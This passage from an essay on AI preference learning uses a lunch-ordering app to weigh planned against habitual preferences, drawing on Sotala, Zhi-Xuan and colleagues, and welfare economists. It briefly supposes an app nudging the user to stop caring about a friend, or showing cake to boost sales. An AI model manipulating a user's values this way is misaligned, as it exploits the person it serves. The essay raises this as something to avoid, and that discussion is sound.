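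He suggests that a learner could use this flexibility to nudge people towards values that are easier to satisfy, if their existing values support the nudging. That condition is essential because an app could otherwise solve the Friday lunch problem by gradually persuading Lena not to care about Omar.

Sotala acknowledges that his account doesn't yet allow for several learning systems in the brain or for less emotional kinds of moral reasoning, and that it is too vague to make new predictions. It therefore suggests what a learner should look for, but not yet how to weigh one system against another.

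Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a general-purpose assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant instead of satisfying its user's preferences, because people construct their preferences from deeper reasons and values, and those preferences change over time and conflict across situations. A more specialised system should meet the standards that suit its own task, and everyone with a stake in a system should help negotiate its standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would keep learned reward functions for narrow tasks, where people are willing to put everything that matters on a single scale.

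For Lena's app, such standards might include ordering what she asks for and not displaying cake just to increase sales. An app that followed them would not need to determine whether she is more herself on Sunday or on Friday. Its designers would still need a model of how cues influence people to tell which displays take advantage of her.

But the same question arises when her instructions conflict. Suppose she tells the app on Sunday not to let her order cake on Friday, and on Friday she tries to order it. A good human assistant might remind her of Sunday's instruction and then order the cake, while a stricter one might refuse. The standards have to determine which response is right. The proposal's advantage is that people can openly discuss and revise a standard, whereas a learner that always favors planning has the same decision built into its choice model, where it is harder to see.

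### Options for an app that finds a conflict

One option is to give each system a say. If the app gives planning a weight of v, then the cake with Omar leads the fruit by

$$4(1-v) - v = 4 - 5v$$

so the app would recommend the fruit only if v were above 0.8. With v = 0.4, Lena's own arbitration weight, it would simply recommend what she tends to do anyway. With v = 1, it would follow Muehlhauser's proposal. Her choices can reveal how much planning influences her, but no amount of data about them can show how much it ought to count.

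A fixed weight also treats an outdated habit the same as a well-founded one. It would be better to find out why the systems disagree, for instance by asking Lena to rate her lunches afterwards. If she rated the cake lunches about 8 and the fruit lunches about 6, her Sunday forecasts would be too pessimistic about Omar. If she rated the cake lunches only 5, her habit would probably be out of date. The ratings would miss some of what she cares about, since a rating on Friday afternoon is a poor guide to her body weight next year.

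The app could also ask her directly what she wants, but her answer would favour the plan on Sunday and Omar on Friday. Asking her which answer should count wouldn't help either. Bernheim and Rangel point out that people have to make this kind of choice in advance, so it would favour the plan too. Asking her whether that choice should be final would require yet another choice, and so on without end.

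Asking Lena can still show whether she sees a problem at all. *Do I contradict myself?* describes its writer's favourite film as depending on mood. The writer would like more control over those moods but would not want to lose them. Lena may similarly be content to plan on fruit and let Omar talk her out of it. If so, the app would serve her badly by making her consistent.

A more cautious app could act only when the systems agree. Bernheim and Rangel describe a version of this idea by Green and Hojman, who explain inconsistent choices as compromises between several preference rankings a person holds at once, and judge welfare by what all the rankings agree on. If a sandwich from the vending machine had a planned value of 2 and a stored value of 3, both systems would rank it below the other two lunches, so the app could steer Lena away from it but would leave the choice between the fruit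 and the cake to her.

This would be a reasonable default when the stakes are low, but it isn't neutral. If the app does nothing, Lena will join Omar 88 per cent of the time, so doing nothing favours her habit. The app also has to list one lunch first, just as the cafeteria has to put something at the front of the counter. For a gambler or an addict, leaving the decision to the moment of temptation could do serious harm, so the case for enforcing a limit the person set in advance is stronger.

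Sugden argues that people's opportunities take priority over their welfare, which suggests judging the app partly by the choices it leaves open. Lena could ask it on Sunday to remind her of her diet and still dismiss the reminder on Friday. The app could also suggest eating fruit with Omar, which might satisfy both her diet and her wish to keep him company. She would have no stored value for that lunch until she tried it, so the app couldn't yet know whether the two systems would agree.
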